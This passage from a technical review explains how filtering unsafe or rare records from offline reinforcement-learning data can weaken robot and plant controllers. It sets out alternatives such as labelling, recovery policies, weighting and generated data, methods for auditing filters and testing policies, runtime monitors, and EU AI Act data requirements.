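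A strict filter can leave almost nothing to learn from. In *RT-Safe*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) had eight AI models navigate simulated city streets while people and traffic kept moving. Of 864 runs, about 816 reached the destination, but only about six did so without a collision, hazard or traffic violation. If these runs were used as training data, filtering for success would keep nearly all the violations, while filtering for safe success would keep only those six or so. In the same simulator, offline reinforcement learning produced 3.4 times fewer collisions per 100 metres than behaviour cloning, so learning from outcomes may be better when clean runs are this rare.

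### Which deletions each kind of learner tolerates

Behavior cloning benefits most from removing whole unsafe runs, provided that enough safe ones remain. Removing only the unsafe transitions works much less well, because the policy still learns to copy the actions that led to the violation. A team that plans to use behavior cloning should therefore filter by run, and should keep runs with small violations that ended well if its safety limit permits them.

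Strongly pessimistic learners, such as ATAC and PSPI, tolerate missing terminal steps. They can also learn from data without violations, but in tests so far their costs have been moderate rather than near zero. If outcomes are partly random, a filter for these learners should keep the transition that leads into an unsafe state.

CQL and IQL need terminal transitions, so a team using either method should count them before and after filtering, even if the filter removes only a tiny share of the data. Methods such as FISOR, which estimate future violations from recorded ones, also need the violations, and deleting even half of them can be harmful.

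None of these experiments deliberately put a policy into the states that a filter had deleted from its training data. They measured how well policies avoid dangers that their own actions would cause, so they provide no evidence that deletion is safe when a surge, a broken part or another person causes the emergency.

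## Ways to keep dangerous data and still learn from it

An offline learner may use the same row to estimate how good and how dangerous an action is, and may also imitate the action. Deleting the row prevents all of these uses, although the person who deletes it usually objects to only one. For example, a recorded collision should not be imitated, but it can help the learner estimate danger. Most alternatives to deletion keep such rows for estimation and limit their use as examples to imitate. The simplest alternative needs only a label on each run, while the most elaborate needs a model that generates new data, so a team would normally start with labels.

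### Which learners copy bad actions

The usual objection to keeping failures is that bad data teach bad actions. This is true of behaviour cloning, which can use a row only as an example. It is also partly true of the many offline reinforcement learning methods that keep the policy close to the behaviour policy. Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, write the objective that these methods share as

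maximize J(π) − α E[C(s, a)]

Here J(π) is the estimated return of the policy π, and C penalizes the policy for departing from the recorded action a in state s. E averages over the whole dataset, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for C is the squared distance ‖π(s) − a‖².

Suppose the recorded drivers approached a box 100 times, 90 times at 0.5 metres per second and 10 times at 0.1. The average penalty is lowest at 0.46 metres per second, even if the fast approaches ended badly. The estimated return can pull the policy towards the slower speed, but a large α keeps the policy's speed close to 0.46.

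Lowering α creates a different problem. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested CQL on a four-room maze. The recorded controller rarely moved correctly near the start but almost always did near the goal, so the first room had plenty of poor data and the last room had a little good data. The policy escaped the first room with weak pessimism but failed in the last, where its value estimates were unreliable. With strong pessimism, it succeeded in the last room but copied the poor moves in the first.

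The objection therefore applies to the part of training that keeps the policy close to the data. A learner can estimate values from failures without copying them if the examples it imitates come from other data.

### Labelling failures

Wang and colleagues use data from collisions to train their wheeled robot's value estimates, but not its policy. At each training step, they draw 256 rows, about four of them from runs that ended in a collision, and update the value estimates. They then draw a second batch from successful runs only and train the policy to imitate its actions. They weight each action by exp(A), where A is the action's advantage over what is usual in that state.

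Collisions influence the policy only through these weights. Suppose two successful runs passed the same box, one slowly and one fast. If the data contain only successes, both passes may have a Q-value of 30. Adding collisions from similar fast passes might lower the fast pass's Q-value to 28. The fast pass then has e⁻², or about 14 percent, of the slow pass's weight, and the policy mostly imitates the slow one.

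The researchers tested four combinations in three simulated rooms, with 50 routes per room. Three of the four use IQL.

| Method | Data for values | Data for policy | Collisions, all rooms | Collisions, hardest room | Successes, all rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate uses | both kinds, few collisions | successes | 10.9% | 25.3% | 85.3% |
| IQL, successes only | successes | successes | 12.3% | 27.4% | 83.3% |
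| Behaviour cloning | none | successes | 13.1% | 30.7% | 82.2% |
| IQL, everything mixed | both kinds | both kinds | 14.8% | 32.4% | 80.8% |

Simply mixing in the collisions was worse than deleting them, which supports the objection. Separating the uses gave the best result, but it beat deletion by 1.4 percentage points, or about two collisions in 150 runs. The standard deviations ranged from 1.6 to 3.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The best method both used fewer collision rows than simple mixing and kept them out of the policy's examples, so it is impossible to tell from this experiment which change helped.

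In demonstrations on two real robots, one wheeled and one four-legged, the policy completed routes where the alternatives hit obstacles or got stuck. It also avoided a pedestrian who appeared suddenly. Collision rates were not measured.

The small share of collisions in the value batches can be a risk. Collision runs make up 10 percent of the dataset but only 1.5 percent of those batches, which distorts apparent probabilities as much as deleting about 86 percent of the collision rows. In the earlier example, that would make the ramp look better than the detour. If results are partly random, it is safer to sample failures at their recorded rate when estimating values and exclude them only from imitation.

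Labelling takes almost no work if the log records how each run ended, but the policy gets no examples from failed runs, even of good actions. If a robot backs out of two tight corners and then hits something in the third, the policy never learns from the first two. If every run that entered a certain corner crashed, the policy has no examples of what to do there.

### A separate recovery policy

Another approach is to use the dangerous part of the data to train a second policy that gets the machine out of danger. During operation, control switches between the two policies based on estimated risk.

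In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate the discounted probability of a violation if the robot takes a proposed action and then follows the recovery policy. If this risk is below a threshold ε, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it follows the recovery policy.

The threshold comes from an argument about dead ends, which are states where a violation is inevitable, such as when the car is too close to a wall to stop. If every dead end leads to a violation within H steps and the discount is γ, any action that enters a dead end has a risk of at least γᴴ. An action that leads to a safe state has a risk of zero, provided the recovery policy then acts perfectly. Setting ε to γᴴ therefore blocks every step into a dead end. With γ = 0.9 and H = 10, the threshold is about 0.35. The proof assumes no randomness and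 accurate risk estimates, so the researchers use a small threshold in practice.

To train the recovery policy, the researchers kept only the 100 transitions before each violation, because the rest contain little information about safety. Common cleaning rules do roughly the opposite. The failures came from a robot learning by trial and error, and many were too alike, so they added a million transitions of random actions to get more varied failures. This takes only computing time in a simulator, but on a real machine random actions could cause the accidents that offline learning is meant to avoid.

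The method mainly protects policies that learn by trial and error, but the researchers also attached it to an IQL policy trained entirely offline. The table shows results from 500 simulated runs per task, each ending at the first violation.

| Task | Violation rate, IQL alone | Violation rate, with recovery | Return, IQL alone | Return, with recovery | Steps under recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
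| StaticEnv | 9.5% | 0% | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3% |
| DynamicEnv | 56.5% | 7.8% | 18.0 | 19.4 | 24% |
| PointGoal | 76.0% | 4.0% | 12.7 | 9.9 | 32% |
| CarGoal | 94.0% | 11.6% | 11.4 | 10.8 | 30% |
| DoggoGoal | 83.8% | 0% | 18.9 | 9.4 | 85% |

These improvements are much larger than those from labelling, although the tasks differ and the IQL policies were very unsafe to begin with. The loss in performance also varied. In DoggoGoal, the four-legged robot spent most of its time under the recovery policy, and its return fell by half.

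If a robot approaches a hazard and escapes, no violation follows, so the 100-step rule deletes the escape unless the robot fails soon afterwards. The remaining data may contain many examples of robots getting into danger but few of them escaping it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues therefore let the recovery policy try unrecorded actions where every recorded one looks dangerous. When they restricted it to recorded actions, it became unsafe. An unknown action may well be better than one known to end in a crash, but its estimated risk is only an extrapolation. A recovery policy for a plant would be more reliable if its data included operators venting the overpressure.

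In *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy*, Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024) train a simulated robot arm to move objects past an obstacle. They keep only the runs in which the arm entered a forbidden zone, escaped and still finished the task. They also set the penalty for the last step inside the zone to zero, so that training doesn't discourage the action that leaves it.

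This method discards random runs, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues deliberately added. The two methods probably differ because their recovery policies have to learn different things. Random actions produce varied failures, which help to estimate risk, but they almost never show how to get around an obstacle and still reach a goal.

In a simulated pushing task, Cao and colleagues' method had a success rate of 96.7 percent and an average cost of 0.98, compared with 78.3 percent and 1.49 for a method that ignored safety. They then ran the policy on a real arm without further training. In a harder sliding task, another method that ignored safety was better at reaching the goal. Cao and colleagues' selection rule keeps only violations that ended well, so it can make entering the unsafe zone look less harmful than it is.

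Both methods rely on the risk estimate to hand over control in time. If an earlier filter removed every record of a certain danger, the estimate may miss that danger, and then the recovery policy won't take over.

### Giving rows less weight

Weighting is less drastic than deletion and works with most existing learners. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, give run i a weight proportional to

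exp(Gᵢ / α)

where Gᵢ is its total reward, rescaled so that the worst run has 0 and the best has 1. Here α controls how evenly the weights are spread. A variant subtracts the return expected from the run's starting state, so that runs don't get credit for an easy start.

In tests of behaviour cloning on 62 D4RL datasets, both versions of weighting beat equal weights on 58 datasets, whereas deleting all but the best 10 percent of runs did so on 39. On one hopper dataset with 5 percent expert data and 95 percent random data, the weighted clone reached 87 percent of the expert's score, while the clone trained on the best 10 percent of runs reached only 5 percent. One reason is that a fixed percentage may not fit the dataset. If only 1 percent of runs are good, nine out of ten runs in the top 10 percent are still poor.

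The paper also gives a small example in which selecting on outcomes goes wrong. A safe action always returns 0.6, while a gamble returns 1 or 0 with equal probability, averaging 0.5. Suppose the data contain 100 uses of each, and exactly half of the gambles won.

| Treatment of the data | Clone chooses the safe action | Clone's true average | Apparent value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| all rows count equally | 50% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
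| delete returns of 0.8 or less | 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| weight with α = 0.2 | 21% | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| weight with α = 1 | 49% | 0.55 | 0.73 |

Weighting damages the clone less than deletion does, but the choice makes little difference for a learner that estimates values from the weighted rows, because the gamble looks better than 0.6 in every row of the table except the first. A weight changes apparent probabilities in the same way as a retention rate. Estimating values with equal weights and then weighting the examples by those values is safer. With a weight of exp(Q/0.1), the policy would choose the safe action 73 percent of the time and average 0.57.

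Hong, Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes each action has a fixed result. Their weighting still beat equal weights in three simple control tasks in which random actions replaced 10 percent of the policy's own. But these tasks don't test how the method handles rare, very bad outcomes.

Very small weights can have nearly the same effect as deleting data. With α = 0.1, which the researchers use for two of their learners, the best run has about 22,000 times the weight of the worst. Suppose a dataset holds one rescue with a scaled return of 0.2 and 1,000 ordinary runs at 0.9, each 200 steps long. Over a million batches of 256 rows, a learner with equal weights would train on each step of the rescue about 1,300 times, while a learner with α = 0.1 would train on each step about once. A team that uses weights should set a minimum weight for runs that contain an emergency.

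Run-level weights also require complete runs from typical starting states. Density-ratio weighting, a method from Hong, Kumar and colleagues, avoids this requirement by learning a weight w(s, a) for each state and action. It raises the weights of high-reward rows and penalizes the squared difference between a row's weight and that of the state it leads to. If a state near the goal gets a high weight, so do the rows that lead there. Another penalty keeps the weighted data close to the original, so that a few rare rows can't dominate.

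Because the weight w depends only on the state and action, good and bad outcomes of the same action in the same state get the same weight, so the weighting doesn't distort their odds. That should make the method safer than run-level weighting when outcomes are random. The protection is weaker when states are continuous measurements, because almost every row has its own state and a flexible network could in effect weight rows by their outcomes.

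The method earned higher returns than equal weighting in tests on 72 imbalanced datasets. It was most useful when runs began in very different places, because a poor driver who starts near the goal can still earn a high return. When runs began in similar places, it was no better than run-level weighting unless the researchers combined the two. They gave no theoretical guarantee, and they measured returns rather than violations.

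### Repeating and retrieving rare states

When emergencies are extremely rare, weighting every row equally may still give them too little weight. If 20 of 200,000 rows show overpressure, only about one in 39 batches of 256 rows will include one. Adding an overpressure row to every batch corrects this, and it doesn't distort the odds of a good or bad outcome if the team samples from all the overpressure rows, however they ended. But over 300,000 batches, the learner would train on each of those rows about 15,000 times and might memorize the 20 cases instead of learning a general response.

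Choosing rows by their prediction errors is riskier. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues found that prioritized replay, which samples a row more often when its current value estimate is far from its target, lowered CQL's score in a maze with imbalanced data. They suspect that the changing mixture of rows moved the training data further from the behaviour policy. Shihab and colleagues had more success with a similar error measure, perhaps because they fixed the subset before training the final policy.

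For each state, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues' method instead finds the ten nearest states in a larger auxiliary dataset, averages them and adds the result to the learner's input. It scored highest in 10 of 12 tasks. In one maze, CQL's score fell from about 60 to 20 as the data became more imbalanced, while the retrieval method's score fell less. With the most extreme imbalance, every method failed.

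The lookup needs a lot of computing and must also run during operation, because the policy takes its result as an input. The method retrieves only states, so it doesn't tell the policy which action worked in them. Averaging can also produce a state that never occurs. If a valve is open in five of the retrieved states and closed in the other five, the average shows it half open. The researchers also assume that rare states usually come with expert actions. This may be true of careful adjustments in a control room, but panicked responses are also rare.

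### Generating the missing data

Neither weighting nor retrieval can supply an action that nobody recorded. In *OASIS*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) studied datasets with very few safe runs. They found that weighting worked when the data covered the full range of behaviour but not when the necessary safe examples were missing, so they generated new ones.

Their generator is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data in small steps. It produces short sequences of states to match a requested reward and cost. Another model infers the action that would lead from each state to the next, and two more estimate the reward and cost. The researchers then train BCQ-Lag, a version of BCQ with a cost limit, on the generated transitions. In the table, costs are multiples of the limit.

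| Task | Cost, recorded data | Cost, generated data | Reward, recorded data | Reward, generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 1.96 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| CarRun | 2.31 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| DroneRun | 5.19 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| BallCircle | 2.62 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| CarCircle | 3.25 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| DroneCircle | 3.90 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Of the nine methods tested, only OASIS met the cost limit in all six tasks. In BallCircle, generated data equal to less than 2 percent of the original dataset was enough. But some results were only slightly under the limit. In CarCircle, the average cost was 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.59 over three training seeds, so at least one policy probably exceeded the limit. The choice of generator also matters. With data from a simpler generator, the same learner met the limit in only one task.

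Yao and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the policy's discounted cost can exceed the allowed amount. The limit equals 2C/(1 − γ) times the combined errors of the models and the learner, plus a constant, where C is the largest single-step cost. With γ = 0.99, a combined error of 0.05 alone allows an excess of 10C. A team with only recorded data can't measure these errors directly, because they depend on the unknown best policy.

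OASIS generates safe, rewarding behaviour, and its tests provide little evidence about whether generated emergencies would be realistic. All its models learn from the same records. If a filter has removed every case of overpressure, the models have no data on how pressure responds to venting. They could still generate a plausible sequence in which the pressure falls and label it with an action and a low cost, and the policy would learn from it as though it had happened.

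How much this matters depends on how the team uses the generated emergencies. If they are used only to estimate risk, an imaginary danger mostly makes the policy too cautious, but if the policy learns rescues from them, an incorrect action can cause an accident. The 2026 experiments by Xue and colleagues, described earlier, are consistent with this. Their generated violations helped a learner estimate risk and made it much safer, but its average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14. They also needed 100 real unsafe transitions per task to check the definition of a violation. A team that generates rescues should likewise keep some real ones out of training and check whether the model predicts how they ended.

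## Checking a filter before training and testing the policy afterwards

To choose between deletion and its alternatives, a team needs to know which dangerous records a filter removes. It can find out before training by comparing the raw log with the filtered one. It should do this separately for each hazard, because overall figures and spot checks can both miss a serious loss of these records.

### A filter with 95 percent retention

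Suppose a plant's log holds 5,000 runs of 200 steps, or 1,000,000 transitions. Overpressure occurs in ten runs and lasts 20 steps each time, which makes 200 emergency transitions. A filter meant to catch implausible readings removes 50,000 transitions, including 190 of the 200 emergency transitions.

| Data | All transitions | Emergency transitions | Emergency share |
|---|---|---|---|
| raw | 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.02% |
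| kept | 950,000 | 10 | 0.001% |
| removed | 50,000 | 190 | 0.38% |

The filter kept 95 percent of all rows but only 5 percent of emergency rows. Deleting the same number of rows at random would have kept about 190 of the 200 emergency rows, give or take six.

An engineer who reads 100 random removed rows will probably not notice that the filter is removing emergencies along with faulty gauge readings. Each row has a 0.38 percent chance of showing an emergency, so the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.9962¹⁰⁰, or about 32 percent. Otherwise, the engineer finds only faulty gauges and approves the filter. For a 95 percent chance, the engineer would have to read about 790 rows, and only about three of those would show an emergency.

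### Listing hazards and counting what remains

Counting every emergency row is more reliable than sampling, but it requires a definition of an emergency. The best sources for one are the system's operators, incident reports and maintenance records. For each hazard, the operators and the data team write a rule that a computer can apply to the raw log. For overpressure, the rule might select every step from 30 seconds before the pressure crosses a limit until it returns to normal. A rule that selects only explosions would miss the cases in which an operator vented in time.

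The team then computes a retention rate for each hazard, and should count episodes as well as rows. The ten surviving rows in the example could be the second half of one episode, which might show a complete recovery, or the first step of each of the ten episodes, which would show no recovery. The team should also compute separate rates for good and bad results of the same action. In the earlier ramp example, the apparent best choice switched once the retention rate for falls dropped below about 22 percent of the rate for successes. Terminal transitions should be counted separately too, because losing them ruined some policies even though they made up only 0.1 percent of the data.

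Most cleaning scripts apply several rules in sequence, so their losses compound. Five rules that each keep 80 percent of the remaining emergencies leave only 33 percent of the original number. It also helps to count the emergencies kept for each operator or controller. Logs that mix several behaviour policies without recording which one chose each action are a common cause of failure in offline learning, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If one experienced shift handled most of the emergencies, a filter that drops that shift's data removes most of the good responses.

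Some hazards on the list will have no rows in the raw log, so the policy will have no examples of them to learn from, with or without the filter.

### Finding next states without data

To find breaks in a coherent batch, the team takes each kept row that did not end a run and looks for the next step of the same run. If the filter removed that step, the kept row leads to a state with no data.

The total number of breaks is not very informative. Deleting a random 5 percent of 1,000,000 rows creates about 47,500 breaks, most of them next to plenty of similar data, while cutting the overpressure out of ten runs creates about ten. The team should apply the hazard rules to the missing next states and first examine the breaks where a rule is met. It should also check that the script marked the last row before each cut as a timeout, not a termination.

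### Measuring coverage

Hazard rules find only the dangers that someone thought of. Coverage measures compare the kept and removed data without such a list.

A published example is state-action coverage, or SACo, from *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021):

SACo(D) = u(D) / u(D_ref)

Here u is the number of distinct state-action pairs in a dataset, and D_ref is a reference dataset of the same size from the same task. The original study's reference was the complete record of a controller that learned by trial and error. A team auditing a filter could use a random sample of the raw log, equal in size to the filtered data. The team must round continuous readings into bins before counting, because otherwise almost every row is distinct.

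The number of distinct pairs is a proxy for entropy, which measures how evenly the data spread over the possible pairs. If ρ(s, a) is the share of steps with a given pair, the entropy is H = −Σ ρ log ρ, and eᴴ is effectively the number of pairs in regular use. The number of distinct pairs is much easier to compute and is never less than eᴴ.

The 2021 study trained 6,750 policies with nine methods on 150 datasets from six simulated tasks. Q-learning methods without pessimism or a constraint needed high coverage. Behavior cloning needed data with high average returns, and constrained methods such as BCQ and CQL did well with either. A filter that raises the average return but narrows coverage can therefore help behavior cloning but harm these Q-learning methods. The tasks were deterministic with few available actions, and the study measured returns, so it provides no evidence about rare emergencies.

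SACo can also miss such emergencies. Suppose the plant's log contains 40,000 distinct pairs after rounding, 60 of them in emergencies, and the filter removes 57 of those 60. SACo is still about 0.999, because 39,943 pairs remain, but the same ratio computed only on emergency rows is 0.05. A high ratio also doesn't guarantee enough examples of each pair, because a pair with one row counts as much as a pair with a thousand. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) used SACo to study factory scheduling, where coverage mattered more than the quality of the recorded schedules. It still warns that coverage and quality together do not show whether there is enough data around the states a good policy uses.

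Theorists measure that more directly with a concentrability coefficient. In its usual form, this is the largest ratio between how often the best policy would encounter a state-action pair and how often the pair occurs in the data. If the best policy would encounter overpressure as often as it occurs in the raw log, and all emergency rows are treated as one group, the ratio for that group is 1 in the raw log and 19 after filtering. Removing the last ten emergency rows as well would make the ratio infinite but lower overall retention by only 0.001 percentage points. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an infinite coefficient makes improvement impossible without further assumptions. The coefficient is hard to use in practice because nobody knows exactly how often the best policy would encounter each state-action pair.

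A more practical check is to put all channels on a common scale and measure the distance from each removed row to its nearest kept row. If that distance is typical of the distances between neighbouring kept rows, the removed row was probably redundant. If it is many times larger, nothing similar remains in the data. Reading the most distant rows first is also far more efficient than reading rows at random. If all 190 deleted emergencies are among the 500 most distant removed rows, a random sample of 100 from those 500 will contain about 38 of them.

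After filtering, a state can still have close neighbours in the data even though the right action is gone. This happens, for example, if the filter kept the rows in which operators ignored high pressure and removed those in which they vented. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests measuring the distance from a proposed action to the nearest logged actions, with a larger distance meaning less support. Measuring the distance from each removed action to the nearest kept actions in similar states would reveal the missing venting. All such distances depend on scaling. If only one of a log's 200 channels records pressure, the other 199 can hide a dangerous difference.

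### Archiving the removed rows

These comparisons are possible only while the removed rows still exist. The simplest way to keep them is to leave them in the raw log and add a column that names the rule that excluded each row. A team that must store the rows separately should record each row's run number, step number, rule and script version, since it can't put the trajectories back together without the run and step numbers.

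The archive also provides test cases, but a policy shouldn't be tested on cases used to train it. With only ten overpressure episodes, setting three aside for testing removes 30 percent of them from the training data. The team can instead train several policies, leaving out a different pair of episodes each time, and test each policy on the pair left out of its training data.

### Training with and without the filter

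The team can see the filter's effect most clearly by training one set of policies on the raw data and another on the filtered data. Training a third set on a random subset of the raw data, the same size as the filtered data, separates the effect of which transitions the filter removed from the effect of having less data.

Each dataset needs several training seeds and its own search for good settings. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) trained four offline methods using 64 combinations of learning rate and weighting strength, with five seeds each. On one maze task, two of the methods came within a tenth of their best success rate with 59 and 66 percent of the combinations, but the other two did so with only 3 percent. For those two, a team that tries eight random combinations has a 22 percent chance of finding a good one. If it finds one for the filtered data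 but not for the raw data, the filter looks much better than it is. The pattern differed on two robot-arm tasks, so a method that is easy to tune on one task may not be on another.

Töpperwien and colleagues summarize results from five seeds with the mean of the middle three, which makes comparisons between methods more stable. For safety, the worst seed matters too, because a company deploys one policy, not an average. That policy itself has to pass the tests below.

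### Testing the policy on removed states

The easiest test is to run the trained policy on each archived state and record its action. Suppose operators vented soon after the pressure crossed the limit in nine of the ten episodes. If the policy trained on raw data does so in eight and the policy trained on filtered data in two, the filter has probably removed the transitions that taught the policy to vent. The learned Q-values can also be checked against the archive. If runs with overpressure returned −80 on average from a certain point and the policy's estimate there is +12, the learned values don't reflect the danger.

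Disagreement with the operators isn't always a mistake, since they may have chosen badly or more than one action may work. The test also covers only single steps. A policy may vent correctly at the recorded pressures, but when it is in control, its earlier actions may already have let the pressure go much higher.

A team can use a simulator to test the policy's whole response if it can start runs in the removed states. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) started a simulated car in 181 states where it was still safe but heading towards a collision. Ordinary test runs would rarely have started in such states.

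Before relying on a simulator, the team should replay the operators' recorded actions in it and check that the pressure rises and falls as it did in the plant. A simulator fitted to filtered data will probably fail this check. No policy can recover from some states, and the filter may have removed some of these, so the team should compare the policy trained on filtered data with what operators or the policy trained on raw data achieve from the same starting state.

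Starting both policies from identical states makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the two policies have the same result in 270 of 300 pairs. In the other 30, the filtered-data policy fails 22 times and the raw-data policy eight times. If the two were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2 percent of the time. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a policy's failure rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a failure. That figure assumes independent runs, and 300 variations on ten recorded episodes are not independent because they cover only ten kinds of overpressure.

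### Why off-policy evaluation can miss the problem

Teams without a simulator often turn to off-policy evaluation, which uses data from other policies or people to estimate how well a policy would do. It has two basic approaches, which some methods combine.

Importance sampling estimates the new policy's performance by weighting recorded rewards by the ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to the recorded policy's. If the new policy vents with probability 0.9 where operators vented with probability 0.1, a step with venting gets a weight of 9. Two such steps in one run multiply to a weight of 81, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) warns that these ratios can become extremely large when the recorded policy rarely took an action. If it never took the action, the data contain little or no information about the result.

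Fitted Q-evaluation learns Q-values for a fixed policy π. Its target for a non-terminal row is

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

Fitted Q-evaluation updates its Q-values using the next action that π would take, whereas Q-learning uses the highest-valued next action. It estimates the policy's value as the policy's average Q-value over the recorded starting states.

The method was accurate in *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026), which applied it to robot policies that act on camera images. On simulated tasks of up to 520 steps, its estimates of the return were off by 5.63 percent, compared with 54.4 percent for the best method that generated whole runs with a learned video model. The human demonstrations for these tasks were all successful, and Deng and colleagues added 25 runs per task from partly trained policies. With only successes, every final target would be 1, and no recorded outcome would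 lower the estimates.

Their work also shows why average accuracy isn't enough. In the plant example, one run in 500 meets overpressure. A policy that fails in all of those runs would lower the average success rate by only 0.2 percentage points, far less than an error of 5 or 6 percent. The team should estimate the value from emergency states separately, although ten episodes will give only a rough answer.

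Evaluating the policy on filtered data is worse, because the evaluation data then lacks the same transitions as the training data. If a filter deletes every fall in the ramp example, off-policy evaluation gives the same false average of 10 as Q-learning, and so appears to confirm the policy's choice. Testing on a held-out part of the filtered data doesn't help, since that part contains no falls either. If the filter has instead removed all data from a state, fitted Q-evaluation's value for that state is a guess, as is Q-learning's.

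Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, proved more generally that the usual estimate remains unbiased if the chance that a step is missing depends only on information still in the data, but can be biased if that chance depends on the missing outcome. In their example, people rate only films they liked, so comedy and horror both appear to get five stars, and a recommendation system may treat them as equally popular. They also point out that the remaining data cannot show which kind of missingness applies, so someone has to know how the gaps arose.

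A team that wrote its own filter knows each row's chance of remaining. Wang, Xu and colleagues correct the bias by giving each remaining row a weight of one divided by that chance. Suppose a filter deletes 80 of 100 falls on the ramp and none of 900 successes. Counting each remaining fall five times restores the true average of −11. If the filter deletes all 100 falls, none remain to be weighted, and the team can correct the estimate only by using the archive.

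A filter that favours high rewards also makes it harder to evaluate later policies. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) found that companies that concentrate data collection on high-reward actions get less noisy estimates but risk having no information about other actions that a new policy may take. Deleting low-reward rows after collection creates the same risk. Off-policy evaluation should therefore use the raw log, with real recording errors corrected, even if the policy was trained on filtered data.

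### Detecting unfamiliar states during operation

No test covers every emergency, so some systems check during operation whether the current situation resembles the training data. If it doesn't, a fallback controller takes over.

Seo and colleagues train a model to predict what happens after each action, along with several smaller networks that make the same prediction. The smaller networks' predictions tend to agree where data were plentiful and disagree elsewhere. The monitor measures this disagreement for each combination of state and action, because checking only whether the predicted state looks familiar would not be enough. In one example, a simulated car drove into a region missing from the data, and the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place. The fallback policy learns inside the model to avoid both known failures and high disagreement.

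The alarm threshold comes from the scores of familiar runs that were kept out of training. With 99 such runs and an accepted false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. This limits false alarms on familiar runs but does not guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of unfamiliar dangers.

In one simple experiment, the training data contained 1,000 safe runs of a simulated car and none that entered the forbidden area. The system still recognized 95 percent of unsafe states, which is encouraging for anyone whose data lack failures. But raising the calibrated threshold by 0.3 cut this to 43 percent, so a small mistake in calibration can remove much of the protection.

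In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack without toppling the top one. Each row of the table gives the results of 1,000 runs.

| Protection | Failures | Safe successes | Timeouts | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| known failures only | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| unfamiliarity only, trained on successes | 28% | 71% | 1% | 14% |
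| known failures and unfamiliarity | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

The protection also needs failures in its training data. The best system in the table still failed in 20 percent of runs, and training the protection only on successes raised this to 28 percent, although that version presumably also had less data. Another version, which did not separate disagreement from ordinary randomness, failed in 18 percent of runs but ran out of time in 28 percent.

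Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs. A surge from another unit violates the second assumption, so their results do not show that the fallback could handle such a surge.

Filtering can disable a system in which a monitor switches control from the policy to a fallback controller in unfamiliar states. Suppose the filter removes the transitions that show overpressure and venting. A fallback trained on the filtered data may take over correctly but not have learned how to vent. If instead the monitor is trained on the raw data and the policy on the filtered data, the monitor classifies overpressure as familiar and leaves the policy in control of a situation absent from the policy's training data. The monitor should therefore be trained on the same data as the policy, and the fallback on all available data.

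Some monitors need no recorded failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes monitoring for inconsistent actions and stalled progress. *Rewind-IL* (2026) also checks for inconsistent plans, using a threshold set on successful runs, and returns the robot to a safe point from the training episodes. Inconsistency is a useful sign, but a policy can also be consistently wrong, like the clone that drives into a box at a steady speed. Returning to an earlier point can correct a misplaced gripper, but it doesn't undo a chemical reaction that has already started.

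Handing control to a fallback can also increase the failure rate. Suppose a policy fails in 10 percent of runs and the fallback prevents half of those failures. The overall failure rate still rises if the fallback causes more than 5.6 percent of the otherwise successful runs to fail. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), run-time correction helped on only one of four simulated robot tasks. The study recommends a few hundred paired test runs before deployment, with a placebo correction in the same scene for comparison. Fixed protection, such as a plant's trip system, is a valuable last resort because it does not depend on the training data.

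### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon make parts of this procedure compulsory for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers must manage how they prepare training, validation and testing data, including cleaning, in a way that suits the system's purpose. They must also examine the data for biases that could affect health and safety, and identify gaps and ways to address them.

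The data must be relevant to that purpose, representative enough, and as free of errors and omissions as possible. They must also reflect the setting in which the system will operate. Deleting a faulty pressure reading removes an error, but deleting a real spike makes the data less complete and less representative. The article doesn't mention emergencies or retention rates, but a count for each hazard would be good evidence that a provider had looked for gaps.

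Article 9 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to identify foreseeable risks and judge whether the remaining risk from each hazard is acceptable. They must also test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set in advance. A system that only optimizes performance doesn't normally count as a safety component, but it does if its failure would endanger health or safety.

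These duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components and products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
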